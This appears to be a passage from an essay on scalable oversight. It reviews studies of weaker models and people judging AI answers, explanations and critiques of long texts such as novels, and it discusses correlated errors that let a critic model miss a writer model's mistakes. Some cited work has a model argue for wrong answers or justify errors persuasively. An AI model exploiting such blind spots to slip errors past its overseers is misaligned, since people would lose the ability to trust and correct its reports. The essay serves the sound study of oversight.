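Assigning the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy look worse than a real critic would be. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested letting the model argue for its own answer. The judges were weaker language models instead of people, and they worked on nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three of the tasks, the judge couldn't see an article that the other model had.

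On those three tasks, the model chose the right answer 88% of the time. The judges were about as easily convinced when it was wrong as when it was right, so they accepted most of its mistakes. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing a wrong answer but somewhat worse at accepting a right one. Because the model was usually right, judges were more accurate overall without the opponent.

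Every judge, including the weakest model, did best when it read the article itself. So the judges' results in this study depended heavily on how well another model had read the source, even though the sources were articles rather than books. Human judges may be more skeptical than these models. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people were more accurate than model judges in every setup.

### When the explanation is wrong

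Several experiments have measured how often people accept a mistaken explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers in five groups of 16 each judged 20 claims about topics covered in Wikipedia. One group saw only the claim. Another also saw ten retrieved passages, a third saw an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, a fourth saw both the passages and an explanation, and a fifth saw two opposing explanations.

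| What people saw | All claims | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| An explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

The last two columns divide the claims by whether GPT-3.5's explanation reached the right verdict. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw the explanation did worse than people with no help. Some participants said the quotations made the explanations convincing, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong. Others said they trusted the model because they knew nothing about the subject. Raters who judge claims about a novel they haven't read are in much the same situation.

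The explanations were right 78% of the time, and people who read them were slightly less accurate than the model on its own. People took about one minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half minutes with the passages.

GPT-3.5 was less accurate when evidence was missing, but it made most of its errors when it had everything needed to judge the claim. Its explanations were right 80.4% of the time when the ten passages, about 1,900 words in total, contained all the necessary evidence, and 67.6% of the time when they did not.

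Showing raters two opposing explanations raised their accuracy on the difficult claims from 35% to 56%, but lowered it on the others from 87% to 73%. Showing the passages along with the explanation didn't help significantly in either case. Raters may therefore not get the full benefit of a critic's page citation if they have already seen its verdict.

GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but Irons, Cooper and colleagues found a similar effect with a newer model in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026). Their 162 participants checked answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group saw the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI explanation. The last column of the table isn't in the paper. It is calculated from the paper's averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were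 wrong.

| What people saw | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

Although the three methods showed no statistically significant difference in overall accuracy, the explanations made people accept nearly everything and catch far fewer errors. The gap was wider for answers that combined several facts, such as a list of threats to an animal, than for simple ones such as a location. Claims about a plot are more like the answers that combine several facts.

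This experiment is weak evidence about how well critics read, because the articles were short and the researchers had told the model to justify each answer whether or not it was right, though it sometimes pointed out the error anyway. Participants believed that a second AI was checking the answers and might disagree. The 41% therefore reflects how people respond to a checker that usually approves, and an honest critic should do better. But a critic that misses an error and explains why the claim is correct would have the same effect on how people judge that claim.

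Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of a critic's output are useful. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built a model that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict on a sentence. On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters working alone. But the raters did better than the model on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, so the researchers had them judge those sentences and varied which parts of the model's work they saw.

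Only one of the nine versions significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed raters the search results and the selected quotations, but not the model's reasoning or verdict. When the verdict they couldn't see was right, raters judged 79.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. When it was wrong, the quotations did no harm. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the model was right, but when it was wrong, people did significantly worse than with no help.

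The combined system used the model's verdict when the model was confident and otherwise a majority vote of raters who had seen the quotations. It was right 91.3% of the time, more often than the model or the raters alone. The advantage of showing quotations disappeared in a later round, when the raters had more practice and were more accurate unaided. By then, showing them the model's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

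For a critic of a novel, this suggests showing the rater the passages before the verdict, or leaving the verdict out. But the quotations in the experiment were a couple of sentences long, and the raters could also search the web. Someone who sees three quotations about Nora and her sister can judge what they say, but not whether they are typical of the book.

### Reviewers with records too large to read

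Checking the output of an AI research system is like checking a summary of a novel, because the full record of the work can be too long for a person to read. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă et al., 2026) describes a system that carries out scientific projects and saves every query, result and version of its code. Separate audit agents can search these records, trace a claim to the analysis behind it and rerun that analysis.

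The researchers inserted errors into the system's claims and had people review the work. Reviewers with an audit agent reported findings that matched the inserted errors at nine times the rate of reviewers who had only the paper and the code. In a test without human reviewers, an auditor found the inserted errors with an F1 score of 96.5%.

Of the studies with human participants described here, this one comes closest to testing review of a source that the reviewer couldn't read, and its result is by far the most favorable to AI help. Some of the gain came from extra information, because the assisted reviewers' agent had the complete records while the other reviewers had only the paper and code. It also helped that the records were built for checking, with each result stored next to the code that produced it. A novel has no such records, and a critic can't check a claim about a scene by rerunning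 it.

The auditor's high score also means that the reviewers seldom had to deal with a bad critic. This and the earlier experiments suggest that people gain most when the critic reads well and they can check its report. None of these experiments gave people a critic's report on a whole novel they hadn't read, so we can only guess how much worse they would do in that case.

### Is an imperfect critic better than none?

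The usual defense of critics is that raters would do worse without them. Without help, a rater has to approve or reject most of the summary on instinct. Even a critic with GPT-4o's rates catches 1.5 of the two errors on average. People did better with AI help than without it in most of the experiments above, including Khan and colleagues' consultancy, where the model argued for the wrong answer half the time.

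Critics can do harm by making people less careful, as the explanations in the conservation experiment did. This matters less for a novel, because a rater who can't read the book could do little careful checking anyway. The greater risk is that the rater treats an unflagged claim as proven. With GPT-4o's rates, a claim that the critic doesn't flag has about a 3% chance of being false, compared with 10% before the check, so the rater is right to trust it more. But about 14 claims go unflagged, and there is still a 42% chance that they include at least one of the two errors.

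The defense holds if the rater can check the flagged claims against the source and remembers that the unflagged claims are only somewhat more likely to be correct than before the critic read the summary. It also assumes that the critic is as good at catching errors in this summary as it is in general.

That assumption may fail when a language model wrote the summary. The summary's errors are places where that model misread the book, and a similar model acting as critic may misread them in the same way. If both miss the scene in which Nora's sister admits to writing the letter, the summary will name the father as the writer and the critic will approve it. In the OpenAI book project, mistakes in lower-level summaries similarly passed as facts.

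Suppose the critic and the writer tend to make some of the same errors, and the critic catches only 20% of those but 95% of the rest. If half of the errors in the summary are shared, the critic catches 57.5% overall. In the summary with two false claims, it would catch an average of 1.15 instead of 1.9. The number of false alarms would stay at 0.9, so nothing in the critic's report would show the rater that it had missed more errors. The 20% and the half are invented, and nobody seems to have measured either for books.

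There is good evidence that language models share errors in other tasks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after accounting for their accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more similar among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture.

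The evidence is mixed on whether using a critic from a different company reduces shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which measured how models choose the better of two responses, found that judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge. That paper lists possible causes, including similar training and an overly literal reading of the instructions, but its data can't separate them. Some of the shared "errors" may also be cases where the human raters disagreed among themselves.

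A second critic therefore helps less than it appears to. If two critics each miss 5% of errors independently, both miss only one error in 400. If they always miss the same errors, both miss one in 20, and the second critic makes readers more confident without catching anything new. Any two models probably fall somewhere between these cases, but none of the four papers tested claims about a long source.

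A critic clearly doesn't share every blind spot of the model whose writing it checks. In Saunders and colleagues' study, the critic was the same model that had written some of the summaries, and evaluators still found flaws in more of those summaries when they saw its critiques. This may be partly because recognizing a mistake is easier than avoiding it. But the researchers had no list of all the flaws in those summaries, so they couldn't tell how many the model had both made and overlooked. The 45% success rate comes from flaws that people had planted, which are the least likely to fall in a shared blind spot.

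Human judgment is useful partly because people and models make different mistakes. Jain and colleagues' combined system beat the model alone because people stayed fairly accurate on sentences that were difficult for the model. Those people could look up the facts, but a rater who knows the novel only through the critic's quotations can't correct an error unless one of the quotations reveals it. Reading even one randomly chosen chapter gives the rater some evidence that doesn't come from a model.

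Shared errors also limit what a rater can learn by testing a critic. The claim pairs in NoCha, and the 15 pairs a rater could write in an afternoon, contain mistakes that people made up. A critic could catch all of them and still approve the errors that another model makes when it summarizes the same book. To test for this, the rater would have to find the errors in a model-written summary of a book they know well before showing the summary to the critic.
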